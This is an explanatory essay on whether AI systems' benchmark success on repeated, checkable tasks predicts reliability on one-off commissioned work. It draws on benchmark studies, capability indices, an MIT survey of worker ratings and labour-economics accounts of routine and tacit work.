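# Whether AI competence on repeated tasks predicts reliability on one-off work

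## What repeated and one-off tasks are

AI systems now do many kinds of paid work, from answering customers to writing software. Developers and outside testers measure them mostly on standard tasks with known answers, and businesses trust them most with jobs they repeat many times. Much other paid work is one-off, meaning that a client commissions it once, to their own wishes, and it never recurs in the same form. Researchers who study AI evaluation disagree about whether success on standard, recurring work predicts success on one-off work, and anyone deciding which jobs to give an AI system has to judge whether it does.

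Suppose a manufacturer gives one AI system two jobs. The first is to code 10,000 supplier invoices a year, assigning each one to the right ledger account (freight, rent, software licences) with the right tax treatment. A clerk checks a random sample of 400 against the ledger rules and finds 12 mistakes, so the firm knows that the system gets about 97% right. When the system keeps assigning one supplier's invoices to the wrong account, she adds a line to its instructions and counts the mistakes again. Then the firm runs short of cash, and the finance director asks the same system for a restructuring plan, which the company hopes to need only once. The plan must cover which lenders to ask for more time, which plant to close and what to offer the bondholders.

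Invoice coding is a repeated task. People do it many times in nearly the same form, so they can count a system's successes and failures and tune the system. Those counts are the system's track record on that kind of task. Writing a restructuring plan is a one-off, or bespoke, task. The plan is made for a particular client or situation and isn't expected to recur in that form, so the system has no track record on it.

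The distinction between repeated and one-off tasks is older than AI. *Projects and The Project Lifecycle*, from the Project Management Institute (PMI), the profession's main body, gives project managers' standard definition of a project, which is that it is temporary and produces something unique. *Chapter 1. Introduction to Project Management*, a textbook chapter from Cleveland State University, contrasts projects with operations, the routine tasks that an organisation repeats regularly. (Economists use "routine" differently, for work that follows rules a programmer could write down.) There are many kinds of bespoke job, and any one kind may be rare, but together these kinds, known as the long tail, may make up a large share of paid work.

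A one-off job can have repeated parts. Most restructuring plans, for example, need a week-by-week cash forecast, and these forecasts are much alike. The one-off part is fitting everything together for a particular company and its lenders.

### Three meanings of "repeated"

A task can recur within one firm. O\*NET, the US government's database of occupations, rates this kind of repetition in *Task Categories* on a seven-step scale from "Yearly or less" to "Hourly or more". Invoice coding, at 10,000 a year or about 40 every working day, is in the top category, and the restructuring plan is in the bottom one. Recurrence within a firm makes a track record possible and preparation worthwhile. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed how people use Codex, OpenAI's agent for software and office work. An agent is an AI model that uses tools over many steps to finish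 a task. The paper found that 26.6% of users relied on "skills", which are stored instructions for complex workflows that can be reused and shared, and that heavy users were more likely to do so. Few people would write such instructions for a job they expect to do once.

A task can also be familiar to the model because its training data contained many like it, which has little to do with how often the firm does the task. Bankruptcy filings are largely public, and law firms and textbooks explain at length how to restructure a company's debts, so a plan that is new to the manufacturer may be familiar to the model. Processing the invoices can be routine for the firm but unfamiliar to the model. For example, the accounts office may have used a ledger account for pallet returns at the northern depot thousands of times, but no training text is likely to contain that account or its four-digit code.

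In papers on AI evaluation, "repeated" often has a third meaning, which is that testers run the same test item several times because a model's output varies from run to run. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues ran every task five times, with the setting for deliberate randomness at zero wherever the model allowed it. They found that agents able to solve a task often failed to solve it every time. In one of the ten agent benchmarks examined in *Evaluating More with Less* (2026), about a third of the pairings of an agent with a task produced both successes and failures.

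Anyone can repeat a job this way, even one that will never recur. The finance director could have the system write the restructuring plan five times and compare the results. Wide disagreement would be a warning, but agreement would not show that the plans are good, because the system could make the same mistake five times.

### What comes bundled with one-off work

The plan is rarer than the invoices and, unlike them, has a custom brief. Such briefs appear in the Remote Labor Index (RLI), a collection of real freelance projects that the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit, built with the data company Scale AI. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* describes one from a client who wanted an existing engagement ring remodelled, with a marquise-cut stone in place of the emerald-cut one, as a 3D model with photorealistic renders in rose and yellow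 gold.

Some context is also never written down. Everyone on the manufacturer's board may know that the founder will never sell the original plant, but no document available to the system mentions it. In ordinary work, people find such things out by asking. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, note that office work often involves long exchanges to draw out goals, settle requirements and give feedback, in the context of company policy and strategy.

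One-off jobs also tend to be long. Freelancers reported spending 29 hours on average on each RLI project. Length is a less likely cause of AI failure than it may seem, at least on these projects, because the Center for AI Safety found that a model's success rate did not fall as the human hours rose.

The last feature is difficulty of checking. Coding an invoice is a checkable task, meaning that someone can show quickly and cheaply whether the result is right. The plan is an open-ended task, with no single right answer, and judging the result takes skill. The checking cost of a piece of AI work is the time and money a person spends finding out whether it is acceptable. This cost can be high even when the work looks finished. For one RLI project, a floor plan and bathroom redesign, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 delivered a handsome picture, made by an image generator, of the new bathroom. A client who looked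 only at the picture would have missed that the 3D model it was supposed to depict was untextured and malformed.

These features often occur together, but not always. A firm may move its customer records to a new database only once, yet anybody can count whether all the records arrived. Conversely, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, tested models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI do regularly. The models did better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 produced a cluttered chart despite having many examples of the group's graphic style, while a simpler charting task went well enough that Epoch now partly automates it. Both tasks recur at Epoch, so recurrence there cannot explain the difference.

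Most of the dispute about AI and one-off work is about which of these features causes the failures. If the cause is rarity, systems will keep failing on unusual tasks however well they score on common ones. If it is missing context, a better briefing should fix much of the problem, and a firm that keeps written records will get more out of the same model. Others think the main difficulty is checking the work, in which case a job done once is a good candidate for AI as long as somebody can tell a good result from a bad one. Comparing the invoices with the restructuring plan cannot show which feature is responsible, because all five change at once.

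### How testers make a score

The evidence on both sides is mostly benchmark scores. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring method that testers use to compare AI systems. Building and running one involves choosing the tasks, putting a scaffold around the model (the software that gives it tools, time and instructions), grading its output and averaging the grades. Brand and Burnham compared three benchmarks meant to capture paid work, and these choices differ a good deal among them.

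| Benchmark | Tasks | What the system receives | Grader | Average human time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | 240 past freelance projects, mostly with visual output | The brief and the files it needs | Human experts compare the work with the freelancer's | 29 hours |
| APEX-Agents | 480 tasks devised by bankers, consultants and corporate lawyers | The brief and a deliberately messy file system | An AI model checks a list of facts | 2 hours |
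| GDPval | 1,320 tasks devised by experts in 44 occupations | The brief and the files it needs | Human experts compare the work with a professional's | 7 hours |

In February 2026 the best score on GDPval was 74% and the best on RLI was 4%. These scores are hard to interpret without knowing which tasks each benchmark contains. In all three benchmarks, the system gets one fixed prompt, submits one set of outputs, and cannot ask questions along the way. As a result, even the RLI projects, which real clients commissioned, reach the model without some of their unwritten context.

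Agent benchmarks lean towards work that is easy to test. In *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026) mapped tasks from 43 agent benchmarks onto US occupations. They found the tasks heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, a field with 7.6% of US employment. Management accounted for 1.4% of the benchmark examples and legal work for 0.3%, although most of the work in both fields is digital. The researchers attribute this imbalance to test designers favouring domains where they can easily state a task and verify the result. A restructuring plan involves both management and legal work, so these benchmarks barely cover it.

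Scores also depend on the scaffold. In the first RLI runs, models had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. For newer models, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours, installed more than 30 professional applications and added a second agent that criticises each draft as a demanding client would. The best automation rate, the share of projects where human judges rate the AI's work at least as good as the professional's, rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in less than a year. Models and scaffolds both improved over that time, so the published rates do not show how much each contributed.

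The audit in *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) traced seven failures, 4.7% of those recorded, to broken tasks rather than to the agents. Several of these tasks sent agents to dead search engines or to the puzzles that websites use to block bots.

Averages can also mislead because they measure different things. An automation rate counts whole projects, whereas Hong and colleagues scored each model by the share of items it met on a checklist of what the researchers would expect from an employee. The leading models averaged 65% on this checklist, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back every one of those pieces of work had a person submitted it.

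Competence is the share of a set of tasks that a system completes to a stated standard, and a well-made benchmark average measures it. Reliability is how far people can count on the system for a given task, which depends on whether it succeeds consistently, copes with changes, and fails only in foreseeable and limited ways. Two invoice systems can be equally competent, each right 97% of the time, but differ in reliability. If one gets every foreign-currency invoice wrong and nothing else, the firm can send those to a clerk and rely on the system for the rest. If the other makes errors at random, it may occasionally approve a large payment twice. Rabanser and colleagues, who draw their account of reliability from aviation and nuclear engineering, write that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant but unacceptable working unattended.

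### Three things a score might predict

Psychologists call the link between a test score and later performance predictive validity. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) applies the term to AI, where it means that a score predicts how a system performs after deployment. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) pairs it with ecological validity, the relevance of a test to real-world settings. But "predicts performance" is too vague, because people want different predictions from the same score.

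Someone choosing between two systems only needs to know which ranks higher. Rankings carry over fairly well to new tasks of the same kind. In *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026), 25 leaderboard entries ranked in almost the same order on tasks the testers had held back as on the public tasks (a rank correlation of 0.87, where 1 is the identical order). Rankings can change when the kind of work changes. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, reports that OpenAI's model leads Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 on Epoch's overall index of capabilities but trails it by 164 to 167 on software. The top-ranked system may still not be good enough. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of that index, on Epoch's own work, and none met the standard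 for employees.

A manager deciding how many reviewers to hire needs to know how often the system will succeed on other work. A score can rank systems correctly and still be far off on how often they succeed. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge to replace its human graders and tuned it on older models. On two newer models, it gave success rates of 17.9% and 18.8%, while human judges found 6.25% and 8.33%, yet its ranking of the models closely matched theirs. The error came from the grader, but a change of tasks could also leave the ranking right and the rates wrong.

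The finance director has one restructuring plan to submit, and she can't tell from a ranking of systems or a success rate whether it will be sound. Success on a single task can be predicted to some extent. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025) used 18 rubrics to rate the demands of each task and built an ability profile for each system. Using both, they predicted success on individual new tasks better than the simpler methods they compared, even on benchmarks that were new to their method. But they needed a description of the task as well as a record of the system, and a benchmark average contains no description of the director's plan.

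The question is how well a system's score on repeated, mostly checkable tasks predicts three things: whether it will do better than another system on one-off work, what share of one-off jobs it will complete to a professional standard, and whether it will succeed on a particular one-off job.

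## The case that competence carries over to one-off work

People who expect competence to carry over point out that developers now train a single model on a very broad mix of text and then on many kinds of task, so a job that is rare for a client isn't necessarily rare for the model. Even if no earlier restructuring closely resembles the manufacturer's, most parts of the plan are familiar, such as the cash forecast, the comparison of plants and the letter to the lenders. They therefore expect the system to do about as well on the plan as on other jobs of similar difficulty, even though it has no track record on restructuring.

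The argument matters most for rare, specialized tasks. Nobody would pay to build a system that only drafts bondholder offers for mid-sized manufacturers, but no such system is needed if a general model gets better at this work whenever its developer improves it at anything.

Whether models improve in that way is disputed. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes two possibilities. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs how well a model does on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who raises it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, and models get better at many things at once only because developers work on each. AlphaGo, which played Go better than any human but could do nothing else, fits the contingent picture. Early large language models fit the deep one, since they outdid programs specialised for particular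 language tasks after being trained only to predict the next word of web text.

If the link between competence on repeated tasks and reliability on one-off work is deep, the restructuring plan improves with every new model. If the link is contingent, the plan improves when a developer pays for training on restructuring, and developers have the least reason to pay for training on the rarest jobs.

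### Scores that rise together

The main evidence for a general ability is that models which do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Epoch AI compared how different benchmarks rank the same models and found a median rank correlation of 0.73. The correlation was almost as high between benchmarks from different categories, such as maths and coding (0.68), as between benchmarks from the same category (0.79). Some of this correlation comes from comparing old models with new ones, since a 2025 model will beat one from 2019 on almost any test.

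Epoch uses the agreement to combine many benchmarks into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). This is the overall index on which GPT-6 Astra narrowly leads Claude Fable 5.1. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, set out the method. They give each model a capability, C, and each benchmark a difficulty, D, and a slope, α. They then assume that a model's score on a benchmark is

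score = σ(α × (C − D)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

The function σ converts any number to a value between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50%, and the slope determines how quickly scores climb as capability rises. The researchers estimated a capability of 2.65 for GPT-5 and 1.97 for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On an imaginary benchmark with a difficulty of 2.3 and a slope of 4, the formula gives scores of 80% for GPT-5 and 21% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

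Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible pairings of their 179 models with their 38 benchmarks. A program adjusts all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes until the predicted scores come as close as possible to the real ones. Because the models' tests overlap, this puts all the models on one scale, even those that never took the same test. Epoch AI then stretches the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet gets 130 and GPT-5 gets 150, and leaves out any model with fewer than four benchmark scores. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, in November 2026 Epoch adopted a Bayesian version of the statistical model, which gives better-justified estimates of uncertainty.

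Ho and colleagues compared a single-number index with the "time horizons" that the evaluation group METR measures. A model's time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, that it can complete at a given success rate. The index accounted for 85% of the variation in (log) time horizons, while the median for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data was 62%. METR's tasks are mostly software and research problems with clear answers, so this shows competence carrying over from some checkable tasks to others.

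*One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) studied tasks closer to paid work. It used a leaderboard of 12 benchmarks, four of which, including GDPval, imitate professional or agentic work. Zhu hid the scores on each of these four in turn and tried to predict them from the models' results on the other 11. A simple average of the other scores explained 77% of the variation between models. Three factors, which are hidden dimensions that statisticians infer from scores that move together, explained 81%. A buyer who knew only a model's general standing would therefore have had a good idea of how it ranked on GDPval.

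### What a shared factor leaves open

A correlation between scores on repeated and one-off tasks shows which models are better, but it can be perfect even when every model is bad at the one-off work. Suppose three models code 80%, 90% and 97% of invoices correctly, and produce acceptable restructuring plans 1%, 2% and 3% of the time. The invoice scores would rank the models perfectly on restructuring, but a finance director would be wrong to trust any of them to write the plan.

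The ECI formula has the same gap, because it gives an expected score only for a benchmark whose difficulty and slope Epoch has estimated from many models' results. Epoch AI lists GPT-5 mini with an index of about 142 and scores of 78% on a mock maths competition exam and 19% on FrontierMath, a much harder maths test. Nobody has estimated the difficulty, D, of the manufacturer's plan, so an index value can't be converted into a chance of success on it. An index point also doesn't correspond to a fixed amount of useful work. According to Epoch AI, the best models have gained 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared. But the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that the size of a point depends on modelling assumptions, much as it does for IQ.

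Scores may also rise together because the tests are alike. In *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026), a single factor explained 75% of the variation among 156 models on ten widely used benchmarks. The researchers saw this partly as a flaw in the benchmarks, many of which measure the same thing. Scores on less similar tests can be only weakly related. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) found positive correlations between all the benchmarks it compared, but the correlation between writing code and answering hard general-knowledge questions was only 0.04. That figure is rough, because some of the paper's comparisons rest on as few as five models.

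A shared factor looks much the same whether the correlation between benchmarks is deep or contingent. If developers work on everything at once, all scores rise together whether or not any ability carries over. Zhu found that release date alone accounted for half the variation in his main factor. When he removed the effect of date, the factor's share of the variation that benchmarks have in common fell from 74.5% to 59.6%, though the size of that fall is very uncertain because he had only 96 model configurations.

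After accounting for the general factor, Epoch AI found a weaker pattern, which it named "Claudiness". Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks but worse at vision and advanced maths, and the top five were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Anthropic had concentrated on agentic coding, and without similar investment in maths, its models were not exceptional there. Epoch treats this as slight evidence for the contingent world. It counts against the most ambitious version of the argument from general training, though it comes from differences among leading models, all of which were improving at nearly everything.

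### The MIT FutureTech study

Correlations between benchmarks cannot show how often a model's work is good enough to use. In *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) at MIT's FutureTech group asked experienced workers about this, using a much wider range of tasks than any benchmark covers. They started with the 18,786 tasks in O\*NET and used GPT-4 to select the 11,768 on which a language model might save a worker at least 10% of the time. GPT-5 then wrote scenarios of up to about 150 words for each task, and the researchers used it again to discard any that needed more than text or left out necessary information.

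The scenarios range from routine to custom work. In one, a restaurant's till has failed and a waiter has to write three separate bills for a table of five, with happy-hour discounts and two tax rates. One model split a calamari dish between two bills but charged each of them $6, the discounted price of the whole dish. Another scenario is a brief that no other client is likely to send in exactly the same form. A manufacturer with 1,200 employees, two sites, three shifts and a union wants a nine-month programme to develop future leaders, with a budget of $150,000.

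For each scenario, five of 41 models each wrote an answer of up to 700 words. A worker with at least six months' experience in the occupation first confirmed that the scenario was realistic and representative. The worker then rated the five answers from 1 to 9, according to how a manager would see them, without being told that AI had written them. An answer rated 1 to 3 needs substantial or complete reworking, one rated 4 to 6 is useful after editing, and one rated 7 or higher is usable without edits. The data cover 6,648 types of task, 12,078 scenarios and 60,845 ratings.

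| Rating | Standard | Share of all answers | Projection for the best models in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 or more | Minimally sufficient without edits | 60% | 88–97% |
| 8 or more | As good as an average worker's | 50% | 85–96% |
| 9 | Better than an average worker's | 27% | 78–91% |

The shares in the table are averages over all 41 models, including some small and old ones. Among the best models of each period, success (a rating of 7 or more) on tasks that take a person about an hour and a half rose from roughly 60% in mid-2024 to just over 70% in the third quarter of 2025.

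Success also varied less between fields than one might expect, ranging from 49.8% in legal work to 69.0% in the text-based parts of installation, maintenance and repair. It was 56.0% in management and 55.6% in business and finance. A restructuring plan would draw on the weaker fields, but even in those the models produced something usable about half the time.

The study's title refers to two ways in which AI could advance through the economy. If it came in "crashing waves", models would go from failing to succeeding on some tasks within a short time while barely changing on others. With a "rising tide", they would improve on nearly everything by a moderate amount. The researchers tested this by plotting success against the time a person needs for the task. They fitted the curve

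log-odds of success = 1.02 − 0.27 × log₁₀(minutes)

Log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. The coefficient of 0.27 means that a task ten times as long had a success rate only about 6.6 percentage points lower. METR's data on software and research tasks give a coefficient of 1.08, four times as large. The MIT researchers found that the curve moved up by about the same amount at every task length between the 2023–24 models and the 2025 models. Larger models, by contrast, beat smaller ones mainly on short tasks.

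This parallel shift is the study's most useful finding for the carry-over view. One-off jobs tend to be long, so a model that improved only on short, standard work would not get better at them. Because the curve is shallow and rises for short and long jobs alike, a firm can expect the next model to be better at its unusual jobs too, even if no one has tuned it for them.

The projection extends the same trend. For the best models, the log-odds of success rose by about 0.41 a year, which multiplies the odds by about 1.5 each year. Six years of this growth from mid-2024 would raise a 60% success rate, or odds of 1.5 to 1, to about 95%, or 18 to 1. That is within the range that Mertens and colleagues give for 2030. They regard the range as an upper bound because computing power may not keep growing as fast, and progress in algorithms and hardware may slow.

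### How far the study supports the view

Mertens and colleagues chose tasks that suit language models, so the 60% does not represent work in general. They limit their claim to text-centred work on which a model plausibly saves time. Even there, a success rate of 60% or 70% is low for anyone who has only one plan to submit. The best models in the study reached 80% only on tasks that take a person five minutes or less.

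A more serious limit for one-off work is that each scenario contained everything the model needed. The researchers accept that this leaves out work that depends on opening files, using software or going back and forth with other people, but they reply that the workers judged the scenarios realistic and representative. This only partly answers the objection. A scenario about the manufacturer's debts could be realistic and still include a fact that nobody at the real company would have written down, such as that the founder will never sell the original plant. The researchers note that supplying a model with such information may be difficult or costly in practice.

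The 700-word limit raises another doubt, especially about the finding on length. Mertens and colleagues reply that the cap seldom mattered because 84% of the answers were under 600 words, and that if it had held models back on long tasks, it would have made the curve steeper, not flatter. But a worker may estimate that designing the leadership programme would take a week, and then rate a 700-word outline of it. An outline is easier to get right than a week's worth of documents, and the gap is largest on the longest jobs. That could flatten the curve, and Mertens and colleagues do not address it in their reply.

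Mertens and colleagues examined several other explanations for why their curve was shallower than METR's. METR's curve stayed almost as steep when they dropped its shortest tasks. Workers' errors in estimating time could explain the difference only if a typical estimate were wrong by a factor of 5.5, which is implausible. Most models' individual curves were also shallow, so pooling many models wasn't the cause. The researchers think the most likely explanation is that METR's tasks have definite answers, whereas theirs often have many acceptable ones. If so, a model has more ways to succeed on an open-ended task, but the person judging it also has more room to be generous.

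The newest models in the study date from August 2025, and current ones are better. GPT-5, which was among the best in the study, has an index of 150, while GPT-6 Astra has 166. The study's success rates are therefore probably too low for today's systems, but the study cannot show whether the curve has kept moving up in parallel.

The paper also doesn't show whether AI does worse on rare tasks than on common ones. The researchers asked each worker how often the task comes up in the job, so they may have the data to check, but they report no success rates by frequency. The scenarios have unfamiliar details, but a language model wrote those details, and every scenario belongs to a type of task common enough for O\*NET to list. The results are good evidence that competence carries over to new cases of recognised kinds of work, but much weaker evidence that it carries over to work of no recognised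 kind.

### Mollick's "jagged AGI"

Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship, holds a qualified version of the view and tested it on jobs that were new to him and perhaps to everyone. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) defines artificial general intelligence as AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks one can do with a computer. He thinks Claude Fable 5.2 is "almost" there, but calls it "jagged" because it still falls well behind people in some parts of many tasks.

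One test was to turn a small USB keyboard with a few light-up keys into a game console. As far as Mollick could tell, nobody had published instructions for this. Fable studied the device's software, worked out how to change the key colours and detect movements of the knob and joystick, and then wrote six games, all without help and at the first attempt. This roughly fits the argument from general training, since the job as a whole was new, but reading code and writing small games were tasks the model had surely encountered many times.

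Mollick asked Fable to launch a business that would earn at least $20,000 a year. Fable screened 22 ideas and chose a newsletter telling equipment salespeople which park and water projects local governments were planning. It read the public agendas of 201 city and county governments to write the first issues, and it estimated the chance of success at 20% to 40%. Mollick would have been impressed if a team of MBA students had produced this plan by the end of a semester. He stopped before launch, so the test covers the planning but not the selling.

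Fable did worse on a task that depended on taste. Mollick asked it to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and to make it fun. It first built an accurate but joyless fifteen-week website, and then a childish game with bells to ring. It also wrote confident readings of poems that didn't account for what Auden had said about them. Fable fixed each problem within minutes of being told about it, but found none of them on its own. Mollick isn't sure whether to blame the model's taste or his own instructions.

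These were single attempts at tasks that Mollick chose and judged himself, so they show what a current model can do on one-off work but not how often it succeeds. Mollick's reservations about the models have also changed. In an April 2025 passage that Willison (2025) quotes, he already credited models with handling tasks they were not specifically trained on, but thought them unreliable enough that people often needed expertise to tell where they worked. By November 2026 he no longer saw simple errors and invented facts as the main problem. Noticing that a course is dull takes taste, so a client can't catch that fault just by checking, as they could a wrong number.

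### What would count against the view

If competence carries over, a model's general standing should predict how well it does on tasks its developers never trained it for. Epoch AI suggests finding a benchmark that measures something unusual and has not leaked into training data, then checking whether its scores follow the general factor. However, outsiders don't know what developers have included in training, so they can't be sure that any test is unusual for the model. The MIT group could run a simpler test on its own data by comparing frequent and rare tasks of the same length in the same occupation. A clear drop on the rare tasks would be evidence that competence doesn't carry over.

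Poor results on real projects also count against the view that competence carries over, if they persist as general scores rise. The best automation rate on the Remote Labor Index, 15.8%, is far below the MIT study's success rates, and no model met Epoch's standard for its own employees' work. These results refute the claim that a high benchmark score means a similar success rate on commissioned work, but they are consistent with the weaker claim that models with higher benchmark scores also do better on commissioned work.

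Some jobs have no close precedent in training, so a system has to learn while doing them. Epoch built EBR-bench to test this kind of learning with a complex board game. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported the first results in July, and they suggest that AI struggles to learn from experience. The argument that competence carries over depends on the model having encountered most of a job's parts before, so it is weakest for jobs that require learning something new along the way.

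## The case that one-off work stays out of reach

People who doubt that competence on repeated tasks carries over to one-off work often start from the economics of automation. Economists treat a job as a bundle of tasks that machines take over one at a time, so an accounts clerk might stop coding invoices but still handle disputes with suppliers. Which tasks go first depends on what a machine needs in order to do them, and the doubters think one-off work rarely provides it.

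### "Routine" does not mean frequent

In the best-known account, *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change*, Autor, Levy and Murnane (2003) call a task "routine" if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules. Their first example is the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns from punched cards. All other tasks are "nonroutine", because nobody understands the procedure well enough to turn it into code.

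Whether a task is routine in this sense has little to do with how often people do it. In 2003 millions of people drove through city traffic every day, and bank staff read scrawled handwriting on cheques, but Autor and colleagues classed both tasks as nonroutine because nobody could write down the rules for them. Conversely, when the manufacturer refinances its debts, it may need a schedule of the quarterly interest on its new loans only once, yet a spreadsheet formula can produce it.

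"Routine" can mean repetitive or rule-bound, and the two meanings are easy to mix up. In the abstract of an earlier version of their paper, Autor and colleagues explain "routine" as "repetitive". The slip is understandable, since programming a task is most worthwhile when the task is frequent, and most of the tasks that firms had automated by then were both frequent and rule-bound.

Their model of the economy has a single equation:

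output = (R + C)^(1−β) × N^β

R is the routine work people do, C is the work computers do, N is nonroutine work, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much nonroutine work counts. The model adds R and C because a computer can fully replace a routine worker. Nonroutine work is a separate factor that computers cannot replace, and it becomes more valuable as computers get cheaper and firms use more of them. If β is one half, for example, four times as much routine work doubles what an extra hour of nonroutine work adds to output.

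US data for 1960 to 1998 fit the model. From the 1970s, people did less routine work and more nonroutine analysis and communication, mostly in the industries adopting computers fastest. The economists estimate that the model explains 60% of the shift in demand towards college graduates between 1970 and 1998.

People who think one-off work will stay out of reach expect it to follow the pattern of accounting, which Autor (2026), in *Some (Labor) Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, gives as a case where technology removes the supporting tasks and leaves the expertise. In ride-hailing, by contrast, technology removed the expertise and left the labour. If restructuring advice followed the accounting pattern, computers would take over the arithmetic of the cash forecast, and the adviser's judgement would be worth more.

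### Knowing more than we can tell

Autor and colleagues explain the missing rules with the philosopher Michael Polanyi's remark that "we can know more than we can tell." Polanyi observed that schooling in the theory of the motorcar cannot replace a driver's skill. People do many things well without being able to explain how, and a programmer cannot code what nobody can explain. Autor later named this problem Polanyi's paradox. Such knowledge is called tacit, and people tend to acquire it through immersion and practice. An experienced restructuring adviser may sense that a bank is bluffing about calling in its loan without being able to say why.

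Machine learning weakens the paradox, because a system that learns from examples does not need the rules. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu therefore separates tasks by how easy they are to learn. An easy-to-learn task, such as boiling an egg, has a clear measure of success and a simple link between action and result. In a hard-to-learn task, such as diagnosing and treating a persistent cough, the right action depends on many details, and there is no objective measure of success to learn from. Frequency again does not determine which tasks are hard, since doctors see persistent coughs every day. By this definition, invoice coding is easy to learn and the restructuring plan is hard.

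Acemoglu used the distinction to forecast how much AI would raise productivity, meaning the output an economy gets from the same labour and capital. He estimated a gain of at most 0.66% over ten years, then lowered this to less than 0.53% because the early evidence came from easy tasks and later gains would have to come partly from hard ones.

Language models have made much of Autor and colleagues' 2003 account out of date. They wrote that very few computer technologies could draw inferences from models, solve novel problems or form persuasive arguments. They quoted a computer scientist who said that idioms and metaphors defeated language programs, and they mentioned pattern-learning software only in a footnote. *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy* (Ide and Talamàs, 2025) describes the change with a grid in which ordinary business software automates the mental work that people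 can codify and AI takes on the mental work they can't.

In an experiment that Autor describes, Noy and Zhang (2023) gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their occupations and let a randomly chosen group use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT finished 40% sooner, and evaluators graded their work 18% higher. Weaker writers gained the most. A third of the ChatGPT group submitted its first output unedited, and the rest mostly made superficial changes, so the model had evidently supplied some of the skill that good writers have and cannot explain. Two weeks later, participants who had used ChatGPT in their actual jobs rated its usefulness at 3.66 out of 5, somewhat lower than in the experiment, probably because real tasks were longer and more complex.

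### What a one-off job withholds

People who argue that one-off work will stay out of AI's reach now point to a lack of examples to learn from, since a lack of explicit rules is no longer a sound objection. Their argument starts with what the client knows but has not written down.

Some unwritten knowledge is skill, such as a sense of how hard to push a lender, which many advisers share but none can fully explain. A model can learn much of this skill from the plans, letters and court filings that advisers have produced. Other unwritten knowledge is factual, such as the founder's refusal to sell the original plant. That fact is easy to state, but a model cannot learn it from other companies' plans. Polanyi's paradox concerns skill, where learning from examples has helped most, but the doubters' argument about one-off work is mainly about facts.

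A human adviser would learn about the founder by talking to people, and AI developers have tested this ability very little. Wang and colleagues mapped agent benchmarks onto US occupations and skills. They found that benchmark tasks concentrated on two narrow skills, getting information and working with computers, which together account for less than 5% of US employment. The benchmarks largely left out dealing with other people, which most jobs require.

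A one-off job also gives a system almost no feedback. The clerk can check next week whether a correction to the invoice system worked. The lenders may take months to respond to the restructuring plan, and the company may take years to recover or fail. By then a lost customer or a change in interest rates may have mattered more than anything in the plan, and nobody will see how the alternatives would have turned out. Even if the plan's effect were clear, the company would have no second restructuring in which to use the lesson.

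### The arithmetic of combined requirements

The last step in the argument is that few projects have only ordinary requirements, even though most requirements are ordinary. One manufacturer might have a standard pension scheme but a strange lease on its warehouse, while another has simple leases but a bondholder in a country with unusual insolvency rules.

If a system handles each of a project's ten requirements correctly 95% of the time, and its failures are independent, it will get all ten right about 60% of the time (0.95^10). About four projects in ten will therefore have at least one part wrong, even though the system would score 95% on a test of any single requirement. The table shows how the share of wholly correct projects changes with the number of requirements.

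| Each requirement handled correctly | 5 requirements | 10 requirements | 20 requirements |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the time | 59% | 35% | 12% |
| 95% of the time | 77% | 60% | 36% |
| 99% of the time | 95% | 90% | 82% |

The same effect may help explain why models that averaged 65% on Hong and colleagues' checklist produced nothing that Epoch would have accepted. A system that meets each of ten independent items 65% of the time meets all ten only about 1% of the time.

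The 60% figure depends on failures being independent, which they rarely are. If all the system's failures fell in the same few badly briefed projects, 95% of projects would meet every requirement. If no two failures fell in the same project, only 50% would. Failures probably cluster to some extent, since a vague brief spoils several parts at once, so 60% is likely too pessimistic for a system that really handles each requirement 95% of the time. The calculation also treats every miss as fatal, but a misnumbered appendix would not ruin a plan the way closing the founder's plant would.

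The same arithmetic also weakens the claim that one-off work will stay out of reach. Raising the success rate on each part from 95% to 99% lifts the share of wholly correct ten-part projects from 60% to 90%. A system that improved steadily on the parts would do poorly on whole projects for a long time and then improve quickly. Combined requirements can explain why one-off work lags behind benchmark scores, but they give no reason to think it will always lag.

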